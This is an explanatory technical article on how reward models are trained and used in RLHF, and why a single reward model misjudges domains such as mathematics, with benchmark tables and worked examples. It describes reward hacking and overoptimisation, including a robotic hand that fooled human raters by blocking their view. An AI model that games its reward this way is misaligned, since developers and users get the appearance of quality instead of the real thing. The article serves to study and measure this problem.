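# Reward hacking when one reward model is used to train a language model across different domains

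## How a language model is trained against a reward model

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its errors, without improving what the score is meant to measure. Language models are susceptible to it because much of their training consists of raising a score. That score often comes from a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually fit the reward model to people's preferences between pairs of responses, then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

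A reward model can be accurate in one domain and inaccurate in another. A domain is a kind of task with its own standard of quality, such as creative writing, chat, mathematics or code. If developers use one reward model for all domains, training in those where it is inaccurate pushes the language model towards whatever it scores too highly.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the method. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to a broad range of written instructions, turning the text predictor GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)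 treats the InstructGPT procedure as the canonical recipe.

### From comparisons to a score

The summarisation work shows the loop in its simplest form. The researchers began with a language model already fine-tuned on summaries written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. They collected pairs of summaries of the same post, asked hired labellers which was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers. The policy then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers could then collect new comparisons with the improved policy and repeat the process. The human answers were imprecise. Labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on about 73%.

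A reward model of this kind starts life as a language model. Developers add an output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. To fit it they borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's actual choice:

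loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, its probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the fitting procedure moves the scores to reverse the order.

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so no particular score stands for "correct" or "good enough". The comparisons also record which response a person preferred, but not why. Giving higher scores to any feature that tends to accompany preferred responses will therefore lower the loss, whether or not that feature was the reason for the preference.

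*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from the chip company Nvidia, still used the same objective to fit a 72-billion-parameter reward model to 82,000 preference pairs. The paper calls the reward model's output "a proxy metric" for the quality of a response.

### Three ways of using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. With n = 1 the reward model has no influence, and as n grows, the chosen response comes from further out in the upper tail of the score distribution. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses; Lambert reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more responses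 per prompt.

A reward model's scores can also be used to build preference pairs. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and draws ten pairs in which the higher-scoring response is the winner. It then trains the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and repeats the cycle with the updated policy. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward model's score replaced by β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference. Training widens the gap between winner and loser, and the probabilities of both often fall, the loser's by more. Standard DPO uses only which response won, so a lead of a hundredth of a point counts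 the same as a lead of five points. Developers can also train with DPO directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The log-ratio then serves as the score, and a language model whose log-probabilities are used this way is called an implicit reward model.

Reinforcement learning proper uses the reward model's score itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the summarisation work, an additional network estimates the reward to expect from a partly written response. PPO makes the tokens in a response more probable if the response scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below, and it limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the additional network with a comparison among a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each score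 and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 receive the values +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do four responses with scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. A reward model that barely distinguishes between four responses can therefore still produce a full-sized update.

Many implementations also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* the full reward was

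R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The penalty was meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It is optional, and Wang and colleagues leave out the KL term, which simplifies the GRPO objective and removes its explicit pull towards the starting model.

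### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Training raises the proxy reward, but developers want true quality, such as a faithful summary or a correct solution. The two can differ because the reward model imitates people's choices imperfectly and because those choices track quality imperfectly. Casper and colleagues stress the second problem. A reward model learns from human approval, so a policy can exploit the difference between what is good and what people approve of. They cite a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because viewers could not tell this from reaching for it.

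A policy that gains proxy reward through such errors, with no gain in true quality, is reward hacking. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The summarisation researchers deliberately produced it by training a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two were anti-correlated. Later researchers have fitted formulas to this rise and fall in true quality. All of this happened within the reward model's own domain, so hacking does not require a change of domain, though one may make it easier.

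Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy has become better at earning the score, but the score only approximates the intended goal.

A bad score leads to hacking, however, only if its errors favor some feature that the policy can learn to produce more of. If a reward model's scores for mathematical solutions are unrelated to correctness or to any such feature, best-of-n effectively picks a solution at random, and accuracy stays at the policy's average. Using these scores wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

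A reward model can have an exploitable error, such as a bias towards longer summaries, and still work well overall. The summarisation researchers had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, but this accounted for only a small part of their success. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time.

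Random selection is the natural control for telling an uninformative score from a misleading one. Lambert includes an exercise of this kind on school mathematics, which compares fine-tuning on the reward model's top picks with fine-tuning on random picks. If the top picks do no better, the reward model or the sampled solutions supply no useful signal on those problems. If the top picks do reliably worse than random ones, and worse still as n grows, that would suggest the score favours wrong solutions.

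### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics suits such experiments because true quality is easy to measure. When the answer to a problem is known, a short program can compare it with the policy's final answer and give a reward of 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. For code, a program can run what the policy wrote against tests. These are called verifiable rewards, and developers use them for training as well as measurement. Wang and colleagues use rule-based checks for mathematics, execution for code, and a reward model for creative writing and general alignment with human preferences.

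Some learned reward models also score correctness. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model scores each step of the solution, and is typically trained on steps labeled correct, neutral or incorrect. A step can be correct without bringing the solution closer to an answer, so a high score for every step doesn't guarantee a finished solution. Both kinds of model are learned, so both have errors that a policy might exploit.

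Three test sets recur in this research. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH contains high-school competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. AIME was once hard for language models, but a 14-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues released in December 2025 scored 89.7% on the 2024 problems and 83.3% on the 2025 problems.

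In an invented problem in the style of GSM8K, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning and half of the remainder in the afternoon, and the model must work out how many are left. There are 72 rolls, 54 are sold in the morning, 18 remain, and the answer is 9. Suppose a solution sets out the same steps neatly but calculates three quarters of 72 as 56, and so ends at 8. An answer check gives it 0, however well it reads. A good process reward model gives the one faulty line a low score. A preference reward model gives the whole text a single score, in which a clear layout and a patient explanation may outweigh the error.

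### One reward model, several domains

Nguyen and colleagues state that creativity is a key part of a story's quality, while correctness matters more in a mathematical solution. A developer with a reward model made for one of these tasks often cannot know beforehand how well it will do on the other. The researchers doubt, mainly for this reason, that any single fixed reward model is the best choice for training on varied tasks. Their method, LASeR, starts from this problem and switches between reward models during training.

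A reward model can work well on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. The reward models from the summarisation work were trained only on Reddit posts, yet on summaries of news articles the larger one agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). This is weak evidence that a reward model would transfer between stories and mathematics, because they have different standards for a good response, while the standard for a good summary is much the same for Reddit posts and news articles. However, Lambert notes that training on preferences alone also improves mathematical reasoning and coding.

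Developers cannot always check a language model's answers instead of scoring them with a reward model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most domains have no readily available true reward. Even in mathematics, a user's question may come without a reference answer, and a proof or an explanation has no final number to compare. If the developer then uses a preference reward model, its scores may be useful, uninformative or exploitable.

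Whether a policy that has learned to hack one task will also hack others is a separate question from how one reward model's errors vary between domains. It concerns how what the policy learns on one task affects its behavior on others.

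## Why a reward model trained on preferences misjudges mathematics

A reward model can misjudge mathematics before anyone optimises a policy against it. It is trained only to predict the preferences in its training data, and comparisons between stories or chat replies may not teach it to score correct mathematical answers above incorrect ones.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a reward model measures only two features of a response, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them with weights a and b:

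score = a × style + b × correctness

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, which here is

a × (difference in style) + b × (difference in correctness)

Suppose that every training pair consists of two stories. A story has no answer to get wrong, so both responses have the same correctness and the second term is zero for any b. The slope of the loss with respect to b is −(1 − p) × (difference in correctness), where p is the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice. This slope is also zero for every pair, so training leaves b at its initial value, but it increases a if people tend to prefer the better-written story.

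The developer then uses this reward model on mathematics. A terse correct solution, with style 0.3 and correctness 1, scores 0.3a + b, while a fluent wrong one, with style 0.9 and correctness 0, scores 0.9a. The wrong solution scores higher whenever b is below 0.6a. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the correct solution scores 1.1 and the wrong one 1.8, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 67% probability that a person would prefer the wrong solution.

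Testing the reward model on new pairs of stories would not reveal the problem, because the correctness term cancels in those pairs too. A model with b = 0.5 and a model with b = 5 rank every pair of stories identically.

Adding mathematical pairs helps less if the correct solution is usually also the better-written one. Suppose a has already reached 5 and the correct solution leads by 0.6 in style. Style alone then puts it three points ahead, so p is 0.95 and training pushes b about a tenth as hard as it would with a = 0. Pairs in which the worse-written solution is correct are the most useful for learning b. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies another kind of pair, in which the two responses are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature. If the developer labels two correct solutions in different styles as a tie, training pushes a down. In the two-feature model, this would also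 make the scoring of stories worse, because style should count there.

### What pretraining adds

The example leaves out what the reward model learned before it was trained on comparisons. The pretrained language model inside it converts a prompt and response into a long vector of numbers, h, and the scoring layer takes a weighted sum of them. There may be no single number that represents correctness, and features that help predict preferences between stories may also carry information about mathematics.

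Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how this transfer happens. If the vectors stay fixed and only the scoring weights change, one training step on a pair changes the score of any other response by

η × g × [h(other) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))]

Here η is the learning rate, g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the dot is an inner product, which measures how much two vectors point the same way. A comparison between two stories therefore raises the score of a mathematical solution if the solution's vector aligns better with the chosen story's vector than with the rejected one's. If careful and careless writing differ in a similar way in both domains, b can become useful without training on any mathematical pairs, but the same mechanism could also push b in the wrong direction.

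A real reward model can also weight style differently for different prompts, which a single constant a cannot represent. The two-feature example therefore explains how the failure can occur, but we need experiments to find out how often it does.

### Shortcut features

Researchers call a feature a shortcut, or a spurious feature, if it predicts the preferred response in the training data without making a response better. The summarisation reward model's bias towards length is one example, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) gives lexical diversity and sentiment as others.

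One way to test whether a reward model relies on a shortcut feature is to change that feature, keep the content, and see whether the score changes. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this during reward model training. It makes edits that preserve the meaning, measures how far the chosen response's score lead over the rejected response shifts or whether it reverses, and gives less weight to the pairs most sensitive to the edits.

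*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies similar edits to finished reward models. In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The better response gives August 2, 1776, and the worse one gives July 4. The researchers added a warning to the better response that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse one calling it helpful and safe. The reward model's preference reversed, although neither date had changed. It is debatable whether this edit preserves meaning, since a person might also trust an answer less if it came with a warning. The researchers also reversed preferences by paraphrase alone, repeatedly rewriting the most influential words until the order flipped. This search shows that reversals exist, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary text would cause one. The tests also concerned harmlessness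 and factual accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about mathematics.

RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, contains a possible shortcut for judging mathematics. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that a didactic opening tends to accompany the preferred answer in its mathematics subset. A reward model may or may not use this pattern, since models trained on the same data can rely on different patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, then edited suspicious patterns out of the inputs. Some of the edits changed BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. They did not try such edits on a reward model.

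### Scoring solutions without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what affects the score a reward model gives a mathematical solution. Their reward models were trained on correctness labels, not preferences. If these models' scores miss part of what makes a solution correct, a reward model trained on preferences may be even more likely to miss it, though the study did not test one.

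The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem and scored them with the input intact. They then removed the question, the first or last half of the steps, or everything except the final answer, and measured how much the score changed. In further tests, they paired solutions with the wrong question or replaced the numbers in the question with random values.

Removing the question generally changed the score least, and leaving only the final answer changed it most. Replacing the numbers had a much larger effect than removing the question, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models mainly assess whether the text they are given is coherent.

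They also measured how each change affected best-of-n selection. The policy wrote its solutions from the full question, and only the reward model received the altered input. The figures below are average accuracies, in per cent, over four mathematical test sets. The policy is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model in the first column and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in the other two.

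| Input to the reward model | Qwen policy, Skywork process reward model, n = 16 | Llama policy, outcome reward model, n = 8 | Llama policy, process reward model, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
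| Wrong question | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

With the Qwen policy, the reward model selects almost as well without the question as with it, but selection adds only three points, so there is little gain to lose. With the Llama policy and the outcome reward model, selection adds 10.4 points. Removing the question reduces that gain by 3.0 points, which is hard to call negligible and is about as much as removing half of the steps does.

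The results for wrong questions also fit a more favourable reading than the paper's title suggests. A solution paired with the wrong question is wrong, and a solution is usually wrong if the numbers in its question have been changed, so a good reward model should change its score in both cases. The models evidently compare the solution with the question when there is one. Removing the question may matter less because a written solution usually repeats most of the question's information.

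Still, a reward model that mostly checks coherence will miss errors in solutions that misread the problem but reason consistently from there. In the earlier problem of the baker with 72 rolls, it could detect that three quarters of 72 is not 56, because that mistake is visible in the working. But another solution might misread the problem and have the baker sell one quarter of the rolls in the morning. It would subtract 18 from 72, halve the remaining 54, and end at 27. Each step follows from the one before, so the error can only be found by comparing the solution with the question.

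### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a reward model computes its score also affects which features it learns. Razin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, which have a separate scoring layer, with implicit ones, which use the log-ratio from DPO. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same pairs and loss.

In the formula above for an explicit model, the score depends on a response only through its vector. Pretraining tends to give similar vectors to responses with similar meanings, so a step that raises the score of "yes" should also raise the score of "sure". An implicit model can raise the score of "yes" only by making that token more probable. Because the probabilities of all next tokens add to one, this can take probability away from "sure", even though the two words mean the same here.

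Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this result for single-token responses, again with fixed vectors. An implicit model has a separate row of trainable weights for each token, and training does not update the row of a token that never appears as a training response. The difference in score between two such tokens therefore stays at zero, and the model's accuracy on them stays at 50% however long it trains. An explicit model can rank the same tokens correctly if their vectors are suitably arranged.

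They then tested longer responses. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the training pairs preferred replies such as "In my view, the answer is yes" to ones such as "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models had an accuracy of about 2%. Chance would give 50%, so training had reversed the order of the paraphrases.

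For a more realistic comparison, they used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat preferences, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems. The table gives the average share of pairs each set ranked correctly, where guessing would give 0.5.

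| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | The same chat pairs, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| Mathematics | New RewardMATH pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
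| Mathematics | Chat | 0.487 | 0.475 |

Implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones to new chat pairs and to paraphrases, as the theory predicts. But they match or beat explicit ones when generalising from chat to mathematics or code. Sensitivity to wording therefore cannot be the main reason why a reward model trained on chat misjudges mathematics.

The explicit models averaged 0.513 on RewardBench mathematics, as we would expect from the two-feature example if b stayed near zero and style gave no help. But their scores probably varied widely. The explicit model beat its implicit counterpart in 22% of the individual comparisons on this test, which suggests that some explicit models did well and others scored below chance.

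The implicit models' score of 0.737 is harder to interpret. They may have retained more of the language model's mathematical knowledge, or RewardBench's correct and incorrect solutions may differ in wording. A difference in wording could also explain why the same models scored only 0.593 on RewardMATH, and why implicit models trained on actual mathematical pairs scored only 0.515 on RewardBench. Razin and colleagues do not determine the cause.

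### Does judging mathematics require the ability to do it?

The reward model may instead misjudge solutions because the language model it was built from is bad at mathematics. If so, a stronger base model would help much more than additional mathematical pairs.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, report evidence that seems to support this view. Across eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's score on MATH and its accuracy as a judge on RewardMATH, where the judge must pick the one correct solution out of ten.

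However, the judges in this experiment were language models that had not been trained as reward models. Du and colleagues had each model read a solution and averaged the probabilities it gave to the tokens of the final answer. A model that can solve the problem tends to give the right answer a high probability, so this method closely ties judging to solving. It also requires a final answer, which a story does not have.

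The correlation of 0.83 also doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of training data. The eight models differ in size, family and training data, and a model trained on more mathematics may become better at both tasks for that reason. Eight models from only two families are too few to separate these influences.

In the same paper, Du and colleagues also compared scoring methods on a single base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It picked the correct solution 27.1% of the time when they used its confidence as the score. They then sampled correct and incorrect solutions from it. Training the model on these pairs with DPO, and again using its confidence as the score, raised accuracy to 36.0%. Training a conventional reward model from the same starting point on the same data gave 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The conventional reward model therefore did not make use of the base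 model's ability or the correctness labels on this test. One possible reason is a response shift, since its training solutions all came from one model, while those in RewardMATH come from 14.

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined, problem by problem, the link between solving and judging in generative reward models, which write out an analysis of two responses before naming the better one. Models that solved more problems also judged more pairs correctly. When the right answer was included in the prompt, every model's judging accuracy rose to about 95%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing the answer, although with the answer supplied the task is close to simple comparison.

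Yet the models also misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems that they could solve. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 10 to a question about the graph of a function. When it judged two solutions to the same question, it approved the one that ended at 4 and marked the other as wrong.

A model can also judge solutions to problems it cannot solve. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is hard in general, but checking one only requires looking up each link. Implicit reward models identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but when the researchers sampled routes from the same models, none were valid. Mathematical solutions are often harder to check, since verifying a step can take nearly as much understanding as writing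 it.

The best evidence for the role of training data comes from experiments that change the data but keep the same base models. In Razin and colleagues' table, explicit reward models built from the same six language models score 0.513 on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat and 0.988 after training on mathematics. A lack of ability in the base models cannot explain that difference. But the higher score may overstate what the reward models learned, because models this small probably cannot solve nearly all of these problems and may have learned surface differences between the correct and incorrect solutions. Training on mathematics also failed to transfer to chat, where the models' scores fell to chance.

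Sun and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off in generative reward models. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which judged correctness accurately in 56.7% of test pairs and agreed with human preferences in 60.4%. Training on mathematical pairs alone raised accuracy on correctness to 62.8% but lowered agreement with human preferences to 54.7%. When they added pairs from general question answering and human preferences, the figures rose to 65.5% and 64.3%.

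## How reward model accuracy differs between domains

Published reward models differ in which domains they judge well. Nguyen and colleagues selected four models of about 7 billion parameters from the leaderboard of RewardBench, the first widely used test set for reward models. Each RewardBench item is a prompt with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct if it gives the better response the higher score, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat trailed OLMo-7B-Instruct and Eurus-7B-KTO by nearly 40 points in the chat category, but led them by 15 to 20 points in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Since no score can exceed 100%, the Qwen model ranked at most a little over 60% of the chat pairs correctly, possibly no better than chance.

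The fourth model, Zephyr-7B-Alpha, had the highest overall score. A developer who looked only at overall scores would miss these gaps. Nguyen and colleagues also had the four models rank the same pairs of answers to MMLU, a multi-subject exam. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 for two models that always agree and about 0.5 for two that choose at random. Qwen and Zephyr scored 0.77, but Qwen and OLMo scored only 0.43. On exam questions, swapping one of these reward models for another would therefore reverse many of the preferences that a policy learns from.

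### Why a high mathematics score can mislead

RewardBench's mathematics problems come from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Each problem has a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) objected that the two solutions differ in form as well as correctness. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can pass by favouring the human style without checking any mathematics. They also objected that a single comparison per problem shows only an isolated case.

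RewardMATH gives a reward model ten solutions to each problem, only one of them correct, and the model passes only if it scores that one above the other nine. The correct solution is a human-written one that GPT-4 has rewritten. This removes the contrast between human and machine text, but it may leave a weaker cue to which solution is correct, since all the correct ones are in GPT-4's wording.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) list results from the two tests side by side in *AceMath*. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model chose the correct solution. Two of the reward models listed belong to AceMath, a family of mathematical models from Nvidia.

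| Model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 95.1 | 34.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork process reward model, 7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |
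| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 |

The four general-purpose reward models, from ArmoRM to InternLM2-7B, score about 95% or more on RewardBench and between 20% and 37% on RewardMATH. Only part of this drop comes from having to choose from ten solutions instead of two. If each of the nine incorrect solutions were as easy to reject as the single one in RewardBench, a model that rejected each with a probability of 95% would reject all nine on 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the problems, assuming its errors were independent. If its errors clustered on the same problems, the figure would be higher. The same calculation gives 89% for ArmoRM, but it scores 20.5%. Most of the drop must therefore come from differences in the solutions themselves.

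The models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score in the table but the lowest RewardMATH score of any reward model. The Skywork process reward model is the weakest of the reward models on RewardBench, yet it beats all four general-purpose models on RewardMATH. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model may do badly on RewardBench because the benchmark's human-written solutions lack the reasoning steps it needs. A developer who chose a reward model for mathematics by its RewardBench score could easily end up with one of the worst. Even so, 20% is twice the chance level, so the general-purpose models' scores contain some information about correctness.

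The same pairs count towards the reasoning scores of the four models that Nguyen and colleagues used, so Qwen's lead on reasoning may partly reflect style. Style may also have helped Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models, which, after training on chat, did better on these pairs than on RewardMATH.

*reWordBench* (2025) transformed the inputs to reward models in ways that kept the meaning, or at least the correct ranking of responses. Leading reward models did substantially worse on these inputs, and the paper suggests that overfitting may account for part of the recent progress on standard benchmarks.

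### Error rates on ordinary problems

RewardMATH may be harder than practical use of a reward model, since each correct solution has to score higher than nine incorrect ones. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured a more ordinary kind of error while choosing a reward model for their experiments. They had language models attempt the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, then compared the reward for each solution with the reward for the dataset's reference solution. Their error rate was the share of all problems on which a wrong solution scored higher than the reference.

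Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a general reward model from Nvidia, performed best. Its error rate on GSM8K was 3.1% to 4.8%, depending on which model wrote the solutions. Its error rate was 2.76% on 4,919 problems from MetaMathQA, which is derived from the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had an error rate of just over 12% on GSM8K.

These figures make the reward models look better than they are, because the denominator includes problems that the language model solved correctly, where this error cannot happen. Dokmeci and colleagues also published the underlying counts, so those problems can be excluded. The table does this for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got between 214 and 239 problems wrong, depending on the run. All figures are percentages.

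| Reward model | Published error rate | Wrong solutions that outscored the reference | Correct solutions that outscored the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3 | 19.9 | 63.2 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 12.2 | 67.4 | 97.0 |

Even the best reward model in the table rated wrong solutions above the reference one time in five, and the original Skywork model did so two times in three.

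The last column helps to explain the Skywork result. When the language model's solution was also correct, any preference between the two texts depended on something other than correctness, such as presentation. The original Skywork model preferred the language model's text in 97% of these cases. When the language model's solution contained an error, this fell to 67%, so the reward model did penalise errors, but usually not by enough to outweigh the other features it rewarded. This is close to the two-feature example, in which a fluent wrong solution scores higher than a terse correct one.

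A comparison with a reference solution thus depends heavily on how the reference is written. Comparisons between a policy's own solutions matter more in training, because best-of-n and GRPO use them, and these solutions tend to be similar in style.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) found errors of this second kind while building a test set for *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They sampled several solutions to each GSM8K problem, checked the final answers, and scored the solutions with a reward model, apparently the Skywork-Reward-V2 they use elsewhere in the paper. The scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially. A "non-trivial fraction" of correct solutions scored below incorrect solutions to the same problem, though the paper gives no rate.

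The two score distributions can overlap even when the reward model ranks the solutions to each problem correctly, because scores can be higher on one problem than on another. For the test set, Pukdee and colleagues paired a random correct solution to each problem with the highest-scoring incorrect one, and kept the pair only if the correct solution led by at least two points. The reward model therefore ranked every remaining pair correctly, yet the two distributions still overlapped heavily. The evidence of error is that the reward model sometimes scored an incorrect solution above a correct one to the same problem, which made the filter necessary.

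Liu and colleagues measured how much such reversals reduce accuracy when a reward model selects among several solutions. They collected eight solutions from each of eight language models for every problem in seven test sets, mostly of mathematics. They drew eight of the 64 solutions at random, had a reward model pick one, and averaged the accuracy over 100 draws. Picking a correct solution whenever the draw contained one would have given 77.2%. AceMath-72B-RM reached 69.5%. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model, reached 65.0%. Four general-purpose reward models reached only 61.3% to 62.8%, although mathematics made up half of the training data for two of them, both from Skywork.

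The general-purpose models trailed majority voting slightly on easy problems and by more on harder ones. They scored 95.1% to 95.9% on GSM8K, against 96.2% for majority voting, and 74.2% to 79.0% on MATH500, against 83.1%. Majority voting is a demanding baseline because it uses all eight answers at once, while a reward model scores each solution separately, and a reward model can lose to it and still do better than a random pick.

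### Results by domain for newer reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers and uses a different scoring rule. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

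The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the leading models. The first four are dedicated reward models, and the last two are general language models prompted to act as judges.

| Model | Mathematics | Factuality | Precise instructions | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.9 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
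| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 70.5 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

The dedicated reward models choose wrongly on 22% to 37% of the mathematics prompts, but on fewer than 10% of the safety and focus prompts. They do even worse on precise instructions, which add a checkable constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", than on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, does best on mathematics.

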